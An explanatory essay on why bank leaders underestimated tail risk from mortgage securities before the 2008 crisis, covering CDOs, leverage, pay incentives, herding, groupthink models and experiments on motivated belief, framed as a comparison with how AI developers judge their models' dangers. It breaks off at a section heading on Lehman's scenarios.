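# Bank leaders' optimism about risk before the 2008 financial crisis, compared with AI developers

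## What happened in the banks, and what is being compared with AI

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 began with losses on American home loans and ended with the failure or rescue of several of the largest financial firms in the world. For years those firms had been accumulating securities whose value depended on homeowners paying their mortgages. The securities normally brought in a small, steady income, but a nationwide fall in house prices could ruin the firms that held them. Most of the people in charge thought such a fall too unlikely to worry about. Bankers call exposure to an improbable but very costly outcome a tail risk.

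The misjudgment is puzzling because the firms' own survival was at stake. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to explain the crisis, described a widespread view beforehand that self-preservation would keep big financial firms from taking fatal risks, without the need for steady regulation. That view now has a counterpart in artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do much of the work of assessing how dangerous those models are, and some observers suspect them of repeating the bankers' error.

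### One home loan, followed to a bank's own books

New Century, a company in Irvine, California, was the second-largest American lender in the subprime market, which served borrowers with weak credit records. Lenders like this sold their loans and used the money to lend again, rather than waiting thirty years to be repaid. Citigroup bought loans from New Century and put a batch of them into a trust called Citigroup Mortgage Loan Trust 2006-NC2. The trust's main contract, listed on Law Insider, is dated September 2006. The trust then sold mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors out of the monthly payments on the pooled loans. There were hundreds of such deals, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff chose this one as their case study in *Staff Data Projects*.

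In a deal like this, the bank divided the pool into layers, or tranches, and investors held different ones. When borrowers defaulted, the lowest tranche lost money first, and the highest lost nothing until every tranche below it had been wiped out. Credit rating agencies gave the top tranches their best rating, AAA, and those sold easily. Lower tranches, with ratings such as A or BBB, were harder to sell.

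*The CDO Machine*, by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, describes how Wall Street created a buyer for the unpopular tranches of mortgage-backed securities. Bankers pooled these tranches from many securities into a new security, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), which they also divided into tranches. One CDO, Kleros Real Estate Funding III, bought part of an A-rated tranche of Citigroup's New Century deal, together with junior tranches of many other securities. The Swiss bank UBS underwrote Kleros, meaning it structured the deal and took responsibility for selling it. The rating agencies rated most of the Kleros bonds AAA, although a large part of the assets backing them was rated BBB or lower. At least half of the bonds that missed AAA went into other CDOs.

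The agencies justified this by diversification. They reasoned that if one BBB tranche went bad, the next had only a small chance of going bad at the same time. An example with invented numbers shows how much depended on that assumption. Suppose each BBB tranche absorbs the losses on its own pool of loans between 4% and 6%, and a CDO holds one such tranche from each of a hundred pools. The CDO's lower layers cover the first 40% of its losses, and the top layer is the remaining 60%. If twenty pools lose 6% and the others stay under 4%, the CDO loses a fifth of its value and the top layer loses nothing. If every pool loses 5%, each BBB tranche loses half its value, and so does the CDO. That wipes out the lower layers and a sixth of the top layer. If every pool loses 6%, the whole CDO is worthless. When all the pools lose the same amount, the top layer goes from untouched to worthless as that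 loss rises from 4.8% to 6%.

That top layer was the super senior tranche, which bankers considered even safer than AAA. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS often kept this tranche of the deals they arranged. So although two rounds of repackaging were supposed to spread the risk in the Californian mortgage among investors worldwide, it could end up back inside a large bank.

Banks had several reasons to keep the top layer of a CDO, called the super senior tranche. Everyone who assembled CDOs earned fees on the dollar volume sold, and bonuses rose with the fees, so a top layer without a buyer was an obstacle to the whole deal. For some time the insurer AIG had removed that obstacle by promising, for a regular premium, to cover any losses on super senior tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that when AIG withdrew, the arranging firms carried on and kept more of the risk themselves.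 The rules let them do this with little capital, which is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before its lenders lose anything. According to *Why such extreme leverage* (2010), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, a bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of AAA-rated mortgage-backed securities and could borrow the other $98.40.

The banks may also simply have thought the tranche was safe. In late 2007 the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of bank supervisors from five countries, reviewed eleven large firms. In *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), the group traced the biggest losses to some firms' decisions to keep super senior holdings that "far exceeded" their understanding of the risks. Those firms had not recognised that losses on the underlying mortgages could grow large enough to reach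 the top layer. The finding is stronger because the supervisors could compare firms that had lost heavily with firms that had not. But they relied mainly on discussions with the firms' managers, who may well have found it easier to say they hadn't understood the risks than to admit they hadn't cared about them.

### Leverage, and the instruments for measuring risk

Leverage means investing with borrowed money. A bank with assets of 100 might have funded them with 97 of borrowing and 3 of its owners' capital. If the assets gain 1%, the owners' capital rises from 3 to 4, a profit of a third. If the assets fall by 4%, an investor with no debt would lose only 4%, but the bank is insolvent because it has assets of 96 and debts of 97. Its owners have lost everything and its lenders are 1 short.

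The example is realistic. Thomas Hoenig, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, told a US House committee that the ten largest banking organisations had held $34 of assets for each dollar of equity (excluding intangible items such as goodwill from both), compared with a more normal $15 in the past. Keeping to the older ratio would have required another $326 billion of equity.

Some banks had been highly leveraged before the boom. The finance writer Eric Falkenstein pointed out on Falkenblog (2009) that Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Bear Stearns each had assets of around 30 times their equity in December 2007, and had been near that level in 1995 as well. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Financial Crisis of 2007-2008* puts Lehman's ratio at about 20 in 2004, so its leverage did rise during the boom, but to a level it had survived before. The assets these firms held and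 the kind of debt they used matter at least as much as the amount they owed. Bear Stearns, for example, financed itself partly with overnight loans, which its lenders could decline to renew each day.

Banks had tools for monitoring such dangers. The best known, value at risk, estimates the loss that a firm will not exceed on, say, 99 days in 100. It doesn't measure how large the loss could be on the remaining day. A position that earns a little on 199 days out of 200 and loses half its value on the other has a 99% value at risk of zero, and a super senior tranche is somewhat like this. The estimate also depends on past prices, and the supervisors noted that many of these products had existed only in good times, so nobody had seen how they would behave in a serious downturn.

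In a stress test, a bank specifies a bad scenario, for example a 20% fall in house prices, and calculates what it would lose, without estimating how probable the scenario is. This can reveal a tail risk that value at risk misses, but only if somebody is willing to specify a bad enough scenario. A risk limit is a ceiling that a firm sets on the risk it will take. Setting and enforcing these limits is much of the work of a chief risk officer, the executive responsible for measuring and limiting a bank's risks. A limit restrains a trading desk only as long as senior management would rather enforce it than raise it. According to the Senior Supervisors Group, the firms that fared better in 2007 compared several measures of the same exposure, changed their assumptions quickly as conditions changed, and made more use of scenarios.

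### From the boom to September 2008

House prices in twenty large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, according to the index used in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014). In Los Angeles they rose by more than 170%. Cheng, Raina and Xiong treat 2004 to 2006, when prices rose fastest, as the bubble itself. By then CDO managers were buying nearly all the BBB-rated mortgage tranches on offer, which gave lenders a reason to keep making the loans behind them. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned an audience of central bankers that financial innovation had not made the world safer.

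Econlib's *The 2008 Financial Crisis* describes how home sales slowed in the second half of 2006 and risky lenders began to fail within months. New Century filed for bankruptcy at the start of April 2007 (Inside Mortgage Finance, *New Century Files for Bankruptcy as Most Mortgage REITs Falter in 2006*, 2007). In June, two Bear Stearns hedge funds collapsed because of losses on their mortgage securities. Federal Reserve officials discussed the case and thought the funds were "relatively unique", though many others held the same risks.

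Rating agencies started downgrading CDOs in July 2007. Investors had been losing interest since the start of the year, yet the banks kept issuing new ones. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee report, attributed this to an apparent effort to keep earning fees and preserve their CDO departments. It also found that some banks kept risky CDO securities on their own books. By the end of the year, the large CDO arrangers were announcing write-downs (recorded reductions in the value of their assets). Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS had some of the largest losses.

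Bear Stearns itself collapsed in March 2008, days after the chairman of its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, had said he was comfortable with the capital cushions at the big investment banks. The US government helped to rescue it. In September the government took over the two giant mortgage financiers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, let Lehman Brothers fail, and then saved AIG. Credit markets seized up, and a deep recession followed. House prices in the twenty cities kept falling for years, and by the end of 2011 they were more than 30% below their peak.

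### Two different comparisons with AI

People who say that AI resembles banking before 2008 may mean either of two things. The more common claim is that AI companies and their suppliers are spending so much borrowed money that disappointing results could set off another financial crash. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, makes this case at length. It cites J.P. Morgan analysts who expected $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and thought the industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to justify it. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion and Anthropic's was $4 billion. Some of the investment comes through private credit funds and special-purpose companies, so losses could reach pension funds and insurers. Returning to the subject in *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, Rajan (2026) worried that AI firms with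 debt must make fixed payments whether or not the quick profits arrive.

All of that could be true even if AI models were harmless. The other claim is that people who build something profitable and dangerous may underrate the danger, as bankers did with mortgage securities. This claim does not depend on AI companies being in debt. It concerns harm the models themselves might do, through misuse or loss of control over them, and whether the people who profit from building them can be trusted to foresee it. The discussion below examines this second comparison.

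*The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026), by the French organisation CeSIA, lists features of pre-crisis banking that CeSIA also sees in AI. Banks set their capital using statistical models they had designed themselves. Supervisors in a voluntary programme could inspect the books but could not compel changes. Rating agencies took fees from the firms whose products they rated, and lobbying determined how far regulation reached. CeSIA wrote that people had identified all of these weaknesses before the crash, but nobody had corrected them.

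CeSIA published this comparison in May 2026 as the preamble to a job advertisement. It asserts that the same is happening at AI companies but offers little evidence. Its argument is mainly about who checks the builders, and less about what the builders believe. CeSIA says the post-mortems of the crisis found the failures "structural rather than personal". The main American inquiry, by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, was harsher on the bankers. It also blamed regulation and pay, but it called the crisis the result of human action and inaction, and said that the captains of finance had ignored warnings.

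### Did they not see it, not care, or feel unable to stop?

This disagreement stems from three accounts of what bank leaders were thinking. They may not have seen the risk. They may have seen it and not cared, because they would keep the gains while others took the losses. Or they may have seen it, disliked it, and felt unable to stop while their rivals carried on.

Economists have argued mostly about the first two. James Hamilton described both in Econbrowser's *Understanding the housing bubble*. Either incentives were misaligned, so that money managers collected bonuses and left others with the losses, or the key players were mistaken as a group. The case for indifference relies on bailouts. Cafe Hayek asked who would lend $98.40 against $100 of mortgage securities without expecting the government to rescue the lender. Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer replied to this argument in Project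 Syndicate's *Two Myths of the 2008 Meltdown*. They accept that the biggest banks expected a rescue, and were right to. But consumers, rating agencies and policymakers also bet on housing, and a homebuyer could not count on a bailout. When people with such different incentives make the same bet, a shared belief is the simpler explanation.

The official findings do not settle what bankers believed about the risks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that many people along the chain from lender to CDO understood that the mortgages would not perform as advertised. It also wrote that senior executives at Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS apparently did not accept, or perhaps even understand, the risks in what they were creating. Both findings can be true of the same bank because they concern different people. Not accepting a risk also differs from not understanding it. Motivated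 belief, which someone holds partly because it is pleasant or profitable, lies between honest error and cynicism. A banker with such a belief is sincere but has examined bad news less closely than good news.

Economists have given less attention to the idea that leaders felt trapped. It is difficult to test, because leaders who never wanted to stop would also say that "everyone else was doing it". The idea is still worth considering because it would explain how a firm could keep adding to a position that its own leaders distrusted.

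The three accounts predict different behaviour. Leaders who do not see a danger will leave their own savings exposed to it. Those who see it and do not care will quietly get their own money out. Leaders who feel trapped might voice their doubts in private, or ask for rules that also bind their competitors. The remedies differ as well. Better information or a stronger risk manager may help leaders who are mistaken, but will do nothing for those who are indifferent, whose pay or liability would have to change. Neither remedy works for a firm that expects to lose its business if it slows down alone.

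## Theory and experiments: how pay and rivalry can distort the judgment of rare losses

Economists have proposed several explanations for why a bank's managers might take on a tail risk. In some, the managers understand the danger, while in others they misjudge it. Researchers cannot use a balance sheet to tell which explanation is right, because the bank ends up holding the same assets in every case. But the explanations differ in what they imply about the managers' private beliefs, which researchers can study in experiments.

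### Pay that shares gains but not losses

Suppose a trade has a 98% chance each year of earning a bank $1 million and a 2% chance of losing it $100 million. On average, the bank loses $1.02 million a year (0.98 × $1 million − 0.02 × $100 million). The manager who runs the trade receives 10% of any profit and pays nothing towards a loss, so the manager gains an average of $98,000 a year (0.98 × $100,000). The chance of ten profitable years in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so most managers who ran this trade for a decade would collect $1 million in bonuses and never record a loss.

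The obvious remedies still leave the manager with a financial reason to run the trade. If the bank dismisses the manager and closes the trade at the first loss, the manager still expects about $900,000 over ten years, while the bank expects to lose about $9.3 million. If the bank instead holds back every bonus for ten years and pays only if no loss has occurred, the manager has an 82% chance of receiving $1 million, an expected value of about $820,000. Under both arrangements the manager can lose only the bonuses, which are tiny beside the $100 million loss. The bad outcome would have to cost the manager $4.9 million, or 49 years of bonuses, to make the manager indifferent about running the trade for one year.

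Shareholders might not object either. If they have $20 million invested in the bank, they cannot lose more than that, and the bank's lenders, or a government that rescues them, bear the remaining $80 million. Before the manager's bonus, the shareholders' expected gain is 0.98 × $1 million − 0.02 × $20 million = $580,000 a year. High leverage can therefore give owners a milder version of the manager's incentive.

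Nobody in this example is mistaken. If it describes the banks before 2008, managers knew they were taking a bad risk for their employers and would have behaved differently under a different contract. But real managers had to estimate the probability of disaster, which is given in the example. The trade breaks even for the bank when that probability is 1 in 101, or just under 1%, so a manager who estimates it at 0.5% can sincerely think the trade is good for everyone. Managers cannot quickly learn the true probability from experience, because a trade with a 1% annual chance of disaster has a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years, compared with 82% for a trade with a 2% annual chance.

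### How hidden tail risk passes for skill

Employers and investors have the same difficulty when they judge a manager from past profits. Rajan (2005) argued in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, the paper behind his warning to central bankers that August, that this difficulty gives managers a reason to seek out tail risk. In the 1950s and 1960s, he wrote, bankers had little to gain and much to lose from taking risks, because they earned largely fixed salaries, regulation kept competition weak, and depositors might run from a bank that looked incompetent.

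Deregulation and competition changed this, above all for investment fund managers. Their pay rises with their returns and the amount of money they manage. Investors rush into a fund after a good year but are slower to leave after a bad one, so success raises pay more than failure lowers it. Investors also compare each manager with competitors who follow similar strategies. A manager can beat those competitors by taking risks that do not show up in the comparison. The easiest risks to conceal are those that pay a steady premium but very rarely cause a huge loss. Rajan's main example was selling guarantees against a company's default. The seller collects premiums in ordinary times and appears to earn high returns at low risk.

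A calculation with invented numbers shows how hard it is to tell skilled managers from those taking tail risks. Suppose half the managers in a market are skilled and earn $1 million every year with no danger of disaster. The other half run the trade described above. An investor meets a manager who has made $1 million a year for ten years. Since 82% of the tail-risk managers will also have such a record, the chance that this manager is one of them has fallen only from 50% to 0.82 ÷ 1.82, or 45%. It would take about 146 years without a disaster for that chance to fall below 5%. Managers who are unsure of their own ability see the same record and may be just as impressed by it.

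Rajan could point to earlier cases. In 1994 several American money market funds, which investors treated as riskless, came close to losing their customers' capital when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly. The funds had used risky derivatives to raise their returns, and some needed help from their parent companies. Hedge funds that specialised in fixed income arbitrage lost an average of 2.58% in their worst month between 1990 and 1997, then lost 6.45% in September 1998 and 6.09% in October. These cases show that a long calm record can conceal a large risk, but not that the managers knew about it.

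Rajan's argument did not fit banks perfectly. He thought bankers' pay was tied less closely to returns than fund managers' pay. He also expected banks to keep the first losses on the loans they packaged, and described insurers and pension funds as holders of senior tranches. In the crisis, some of the largest losses at banks came from super senior tranches they had kept. But a desk that held such a tranche was in much the same position as the seller of default guarantees he had described. His preferred remedy was to have managers keep some of their own wealth in the assets they managed.

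### Herding

Comparison with competitors also affects managers who are not trying to hide anything. Rajan described fund managers who buy the shares in a market index even when they suspect the shares are overpriced, because clients will excuse them if the whole index falls but will leave if they stay out and it keeps rising.

Suppose a banker correctly believes that a boom has a 20% chance of ending in any given year, and her directors will replace her if she trails her competitors for three years in a row. If she stays out of the market, the probability that a crash proves her right in time is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 49%, so she is slightly more likely to lose her job than to keep it.

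David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein had offered a subtler reason for herding in a 1990 paper. Suppose some bankers have real insight into the market and others only think they do. Those with insight tend to agree because they detect the same facts, while the others are guessing and their views scatter. An employer who cannot observe insight will treat agreement as a sign of it. A banker who sees a colleague buy mortgage securities therefore has a reason to buy them too, whatever he concludes from his own analysis, because disagreeing would make him look like a guesser. If the securities collapse, both can blame bad luck that would have fooled anyone, so the mistake does less damage to their careers than it would if only one of them had made it.

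Bankers who herd for these reasons still have their doubts. Charles Prince, then Citigroup's chief executive, made this predicament famous in 2007.

Rajan thought herding and hidden tail risk were a "volatile combination". Managers who know that their competitors are exposed to the same disaster worry less about it, since they will not fall behind if it happens. Their buying also pushes prices further above what the assets are worth, which makes a sudden fall more likely. The example trade had a fixed 2% chance of disaster, but when every bank copies the same trade, the copying can raise that chance.

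### Groupthink: when denial is contagious

Herding explains why bankers might act against their own judgment. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) instead models a group whose members all see the same bad news and persuade themselves not to believe it. The psychologist Irving Janis applied the term "groupthink" in 1972 to policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion.

In the model, colleagues work on a joint project. They all receive the same news, good or bad, about its prospects, and each decides whether to keep investing effort in it. They then wait for the outcome, which is more pleasant if they expect it to be good. Someone who receives bad news can accept it and stop investing, or explain it away and carry on. Denial lets them stay hopeful while they wait but leads them to make a bad investment.

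How tempting denial is depends on what everyone else does. Each person's eventual payoff, leaving aside the cost of the effort, is

θ × [α × own investment + (1 − α) × colleagues' average investment],

where θ is the value of the project per unit invested and α is the share of a person's fate that depends on his or her own decision. Suppose that α is 0.2 and that after bad news θ is −1, so further investment destroys value. If the colleagues accept the news, everybody stops and the payoff is 0. If the colleagues are in denial, they keep investing, and a realist who stops still loses 0.8. Accepting the truth now means living with the expectation of a loss that one cannot prevent, so the realist has more reason to look away. Denial is contagious.

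Now suppose that θ after bad news is +0.2, so the project is disappointing but still does some good. A realist whose colleagues carry on receives 0.16 instead of 0. The colleagues' optimism makes the bad news easier to accept, so denial tends to be self-limiting. Bénabou's example of this case was a bank's staff issuing ordinary mortgages, which remain generally profitable in a mild recession. For the case where the project does harm after bad news, his examples were firms such as Lehman Brothers, Citigroup and AIG, whose strategies would be disastrous if the bad news was true.

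For an intermediate strength of the desire for hope, the same group can settle into either realism or denial if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL).

Here q is the probability people assigned beforehand to good news, and θH and θL are the project's values after good and bad news. The left side reflects the ordinary attraction of believing in the good outcome. The right side is the damage from colleagues' delusions. With q at 0.9, θH at 1, θL at −1 and α at 0.2, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.8, so both outcomes are possible, and two banks with identical staff, pay and information could end up with opposite views of the same danger. If people's fates depended only on their own decisions, α would be 1, the right side would be zero, and the banks could not diverge in this way. A tail risk satisfies the condition easily because the bad outcome seemed unlikely beforehand and is very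 harmful when it comes.

The model also implies that employees have a stronger reason to adopt the chief executive's attitude to bad news than the chief executive has to adopt theirs, because they can lose their jobs if the chief executive is deluded, while a deluded employee does the chief executive little harm. A risk manager who warns about the danger is then telling colleagues something they have tried to avoid knowing. Bénabou showed that a group facing this kind of danger does better if it protects dissenters in advance, even though its members may all want to silence them once the bad news arrives.

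He also applied the model to asset markets. Investors who own a lot of a hard-to-sell asset face a large loss when they admit that its prospects are poor. If they deny it, they buy more, which makes the eventual fall deeper and the truth even more painful for everyone else. They can keep denying it only while no market price contradicts them. In the second quarter of 2007, assets with readily available prices in active markets made up only 36% of Lehman's balance sheet and 18% of Bear Stearns's.

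Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market. His evidence at that level came from case studies and official investigations written with hindsight. The model also depends on how much people value hope, which is hard to measure in a bank's directors. But he found similar results in a version of the model where people avoid information rather than distort what they know. In that version, wilful ignorance spreads when each person's ignorance adds to the risks others bear.

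### Neglected risk

Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, who argued in Project Syndicate that the mistake was shared, had developed an explanation for it with Robert Vishny. In their account, people judge the future by the scenarios that come readily to mind. After a long period of rising house prices, investors don't think of a nationwide fall, so they leave it out of their calculations altogether. This explanation requires neither bad incentives nor self-deception.

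Neglecting a bad scenario also affects which securities banks create. Investors want safe assets, and banks can supply them by designing securities that are safe in every scenario anyone is considering. In the earlier CDO example, the top layer loses nothing as long as losses on the underlying pools stay below 4.8%. If nobody imagines all the pools losing more than that at once, the top layer looks as safe as a government bond, and banks can create and sell a great deal of it. Cheng and colleagues summarise the idea as neglect of risk encouraging the innovation that let credit and house prices grow together. When bad news makes investors consider the missing scenario, they discover that they don't hold the safe assets they wanted, and many try to sell at the same time.

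This resembles groupthink in that the bankers are sincere, but the remedies differ. A well-designed stress test could do a lot of good if bankers have overlooked a scenario, because they should respond when a colleague points it out. If they are avoiding the scenario, they will find reasons to dismiss it or choose a milder one. The theories also make different predictions about outsiders. If the danger did not occur to people, those with nothing at stake in the housing market should have missed it too. But if bankers were protecting a pleasant or profitable belief, they should have been more optimistic than comparable people without that motive.

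### Loan officers whose pay changed

These theories are hard to test on real banks because banks choose their own pay schemes. A bank that already wants to take risks may hire adventurous people and also pay them for volume, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of the pay. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, avoided this problem by assigning pay schemes at random.

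They recruited loan officers from commercial banks in India. The median participant was 35 years old and had ten years' experience. The officers assessed real applications for unsecured small-business loans that a lender had already processed, so the researchers could pay them according to what had actually happened to each loan. In each session an officer judged six applications. Four were for loans that borrowers had repaid on schedule, one was for a loan that had gone bad, and one was an application that the lender had turned down. The main analysis covers 206 officers and 14,369 decisions under three schemes. The payments per application, in rupees, were:

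| Pay scheme | Approve, and the loan performs | Approve, and the loan defaults | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Reward and penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The median officer earned about 125 rupees an hour at work, so the sums were large enough to matter to them. Officers approved 71% of applications under the baseline scheme, and the volume bonus raised that by about 8 percentage points. The scheme with a penalty for defaults made them 11 points less likely to approve a bad loan and raised the lender's profit by about $150 to $175 per loan, roughly 3% of the median loan size.

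The officers also rated the riskiness of each application. The researchers reminded them that these ratings had no effect on their pay, yet officers on the volume bonus gave the same applications better ratings. Cole and colleagues put the increase at up to 0.16 standard deviations in their results and up to 0.3 in their introduction. If ratings follow a bell curve, increases of these sizes would move an average application to about the 56th and 62nd percentiles, respectively. The shift is modest, but it implies that volume pay can make a bank's loan book worse while making it look safer in the bank's own records.

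It is less clear whether the officers believed their ratings. They may have come to see the loans as better because they disliked thinking they were approving bad ones. They may have looked less carefully and missed warning signs, although the researchers found no significant fall in how many sections of each file officers read under the volume bonus. Or they may have inflated the ratings to protect their reputations, since approving a loan they had just rated poorly would look bad. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

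Two popular remedies gave mixed results. When the researchers delayed bonuses by three months, officers put 5% to 14% less effort into screening applications, but the delay seemed to reduce some of the harm from the volume bonus. Other officers received 200 rupees at the start of a session and could lose it by approving bad loans. This had only modest effects on effort and profit.

The officers' long experience makes the study more persuasive than one with students. But a sixth of the applications were for loans that had gone bad, so default was routine rather than a tail risk. The officers were also junior to the executives who decided how many super senior tranches to keep, and they made their judgments without colleagues present whom they might need to persuade or have reason to fear.

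### Laboratory studies of motivated belief

A laboratory experiment can measure beliefs more directly. *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard* (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann, 2023) reports one conducted in Berlin with 286 subjects. In each round, a subject had €8 and could invest any part of it. A successful investment earned 75 cents per euro invested. A screen showed 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds, which was too short to count them, and the investment succeeded if there were more red dots than blue. The subject then estimated the probability of success and decided how much to invest.

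In the baseline treatment, investors bore the whole loss if they failed. In another, they bore a quarter of the loss, and an anonymous partner who shared none of the gains bore the rest. Each investor saw pictures with the same numbers of red dots in every treatment, but in different arrangements. An investor who weighed the evidence the same way each time should therefore have stated the same probabilities, regardless of who bore the loss.

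When a partner bore most of the loss, investment rose, as the incentives would suggest, by about 13 percentage points of the endowment from a baseline average of 29%. Investors also became more optimistic, and their stated probability of success rose by about 4 points from an average of 45%. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues attributed more than a third of the increase in investment to this change in belief. The estimate assumes that the number of red dots affected investment only by changing what people thought of their chances.

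Passing most of the loss to somebody else changed investors' beliefs mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. With 185 red dots out of 400, the investment was bound to fail. Investors put its chance of success at 27% on average when they bore the whole loss, and at 34% when somebody else bore most of it. The average share of the endowment they invested was 9% in the first case and 22% in the second. With 120 or 280 red dots, it was obvious whether the investment would succeed, and beliefs barely changed.

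A further treatment suggests why the risk of harming somebody else might make a person more optimistic. Investors again bore only a quarter of any loss, but this time nobody bore the rest. They were no more optimistic than in the baseline, so being shielded from most of the loss was not enough to distort their beliefs. In the earlier treatment, investors seem to have become optimistic so that they could keep thinking well of themselves while they risked other people's money. They invested more when failure would hurt a partner than when it would hurt nobody. But when the researchers told them the exact odds, which left no room for self-deception, they invested less if a partner would suffer.

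This finding supports motivated belief in general, but not the particular motive in Bénabou's model, where people deceive themselves because hope is pleasant. That motive had no detectable effect in Berlin, but Bénabou cites other experiments that did find an effect. Guy Mayraz made some subjects buyers and others sellers at a future price, and paid them to predict that price accurately. Their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain. David Eil and Justin Rao gave people news about how they ranked in intelligence and attractiveness. Subjects revised their beliefs roughly correctly after good news, but too little after bad news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score.

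The evidence on shared losses is mixed. *Heads we both win, tails only you lose* (Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa, 2019) reported an earlier series of experiments in which limited liability led people to take more risk but did not change their beliefs. The Berlin paper describes those experiments as having detected motivated beliefs among subjects who cared about other people's payoffs, which would fit the self-image explanation. It also reports conflicting results in the wider literature on motivated beliefs. Researchers are still studying the question, and Bosch-Rosa and colleagues published their study in *Management Science* in 2025.

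None of these experiments reproduces a bank's decision about a tail risk. The Berlin investments succeeded half the time, the stakes were a few euros, and each investor decided alone. A bank has committees and risk managers who might correct an individual's bias, or might share it. The distortions were also small, and a 4-point change in belief would hardly matter for most decisions about even odds. But a much smaller change can matter when the risk is a rare disaster. In the earlier trade, a manager who thought the annual chance of ruin was 0.9% instead of 2% would mistake a losing trade for a profitable one. The experiments do not establish that people distort small probabilities in the same way as moderate ones. But evidence about rare events is usually ambiguous, and the Berlin subjects' beliefs became biased when the evidence was ambiguous.

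Bénabou describes similar evidence from outside the laboratory, in research by Darwin Choi and Dong Lou on the managers of actively managed mutual funds. After a good year the managers traded more actively, as if they had become more confident in their own judgment, but they did not become correspondingly less active after a bad year. They learned unevenly from success and failure even though they had money and careers at stake.

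### What would tell the explanations apart

A bank's internal papers may not show what its staff believed. The Indian loan officers inflated ratings that did not affect their pay, and nobody can be sure whether they had come to believe those ratings or were protecting themselves from blame.

Managers' personal investments are stronger evidence of what they believed. Those who knew of the danger should have protected their own money, while those who thought housing was safe would have had no reason to. Managers who followed the herd at work against their own judgment should also have protected their savings, since no employer was judging their private investments. If managers left their savings exposed, that would rule out that they knew of the danger and didn't care, but it wouldn't show why they thought housing was safe. To separate self-deception from neglect, researchers would need to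 compare these managers with similar people outside the mortgage business.

Executives may hold bank shares for reasons other than confidence, so their shareholdings are an imperfect test of it. Home purchases are a better test in this respect. Cheng and colleagues chose to study them because a home is a large part of most households' wealth, even for well-paid bankers, and because bankers' job incentives gave them no reason to overpay for one.

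## Forecasts and risk models from before the crash

After a crash, people who lost money have reasons to say nobody could have foreseen it, and their critics forget how uncertain the future once looked. Documents from before 2007 avoid both problems because their authors did not know what was coming. Banks published research on mortgage securities for their clients, and rating agencies published some of the scenarios they tested. These documents show whether analysts had considered a fall in house prices, how much damage they expected it to cause, and how likely they said it was.

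### How correlation creates a tail risk

In a hypothetical pool of 100 equal loans, each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting in the coming year, and one tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, like 100 rolls of a twenty-sided die, about five loans default in a typical year, and the chance of more than 20 defaulting is around 1 in 50 million.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a bad year, and that each loan has a 32% chance of defaulting in a bad year and a 2% chance in any other year. The average chance of default is still 5% (0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%). But in a bad year about 32 loans default, and almost always more than 20, so the tranche now has about a 10% chance of losing money. The correlation between defaults on any two loans is only 0.17, on a scale from 0 for unrelated loans to 1 for loans that always default together.

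This correlation is easy to miss in past data. In ordinary years the loans default independently, so a record without a bad year shows no correlation. An analyst with seven years of data has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of having no bad year in the record, and in that case would underestimate both the average default rate and the danger to the tranche.

### How banks and rating agencies estimated correlation

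For mortgages, a bad year meant a nationwide fall in house prices. Homeowners who lose their jobs can usually sell the house and repay the loan, but not if the house is worth less than they owe. A national fall puts many borrowers in that position at once.

*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) describes two ways of handling this risk, which separate groups of analysts used inside the same banks and rating agencies. Those who studied ordinary mortgage-backed securities estimated each loan's chance of default from facts such as the borrower's credit score, debts, income and equity (the value of the house minus the loan). They could then cut every house price by 10%, recalculate everyone's equity and add up the expected defaults. Defaults across the country rose together in these calculations, even though the analysts' data contained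 no such fall in prices.

Analysts who studied CDOs estimated how likely the BBB tranches inside a CDO were to fail together by using past market data instead of examining the underlying loans. The data included the price of insurance against default on individual tranches. If the price of insuring two tranches had tended to rise at the same time, the analysts treated the two as correlated. The estimated correlations were low, but the data came from a period without a national fall in house prices. Foote and colleagues suggest that the analysts took the method from CDOs made of corporate bonds, where past correlations had been a good guide.

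Among securities issued in 2006, investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA tranches of mortgage-backed securities that banks had issued without a government-sponsored guarantor, but on about 90% of the AAA tranches of CDOs built from such securities. Issuers paid the rating agencies for both kinds of rating, so the fees that critics often blame for the bad ratings cannot alone explain why the CDO ratings were so much worse.

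Stress tests could also underestimate losses when the scenario was severe. In September 2005 the rating agency Standard & Poor's modeled a two-year fall in house prices of 30% for half the loans in a pool and 10% for the rest. It predicted losses of 5.8% and no defaults or downgrades among tranches rated BBB or higher. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) found that analysts at one large bank had run the same scenario and predicted more than twice the loss. Gerardi and colleagues concluded that Standard & Poor's had underestimated how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices. In a comment published with their paper, the economist Deborah Lucas thought it more likely that the agency understood individual mortgages but had mishandled the correlation between them.

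### Lehman's five scenarios

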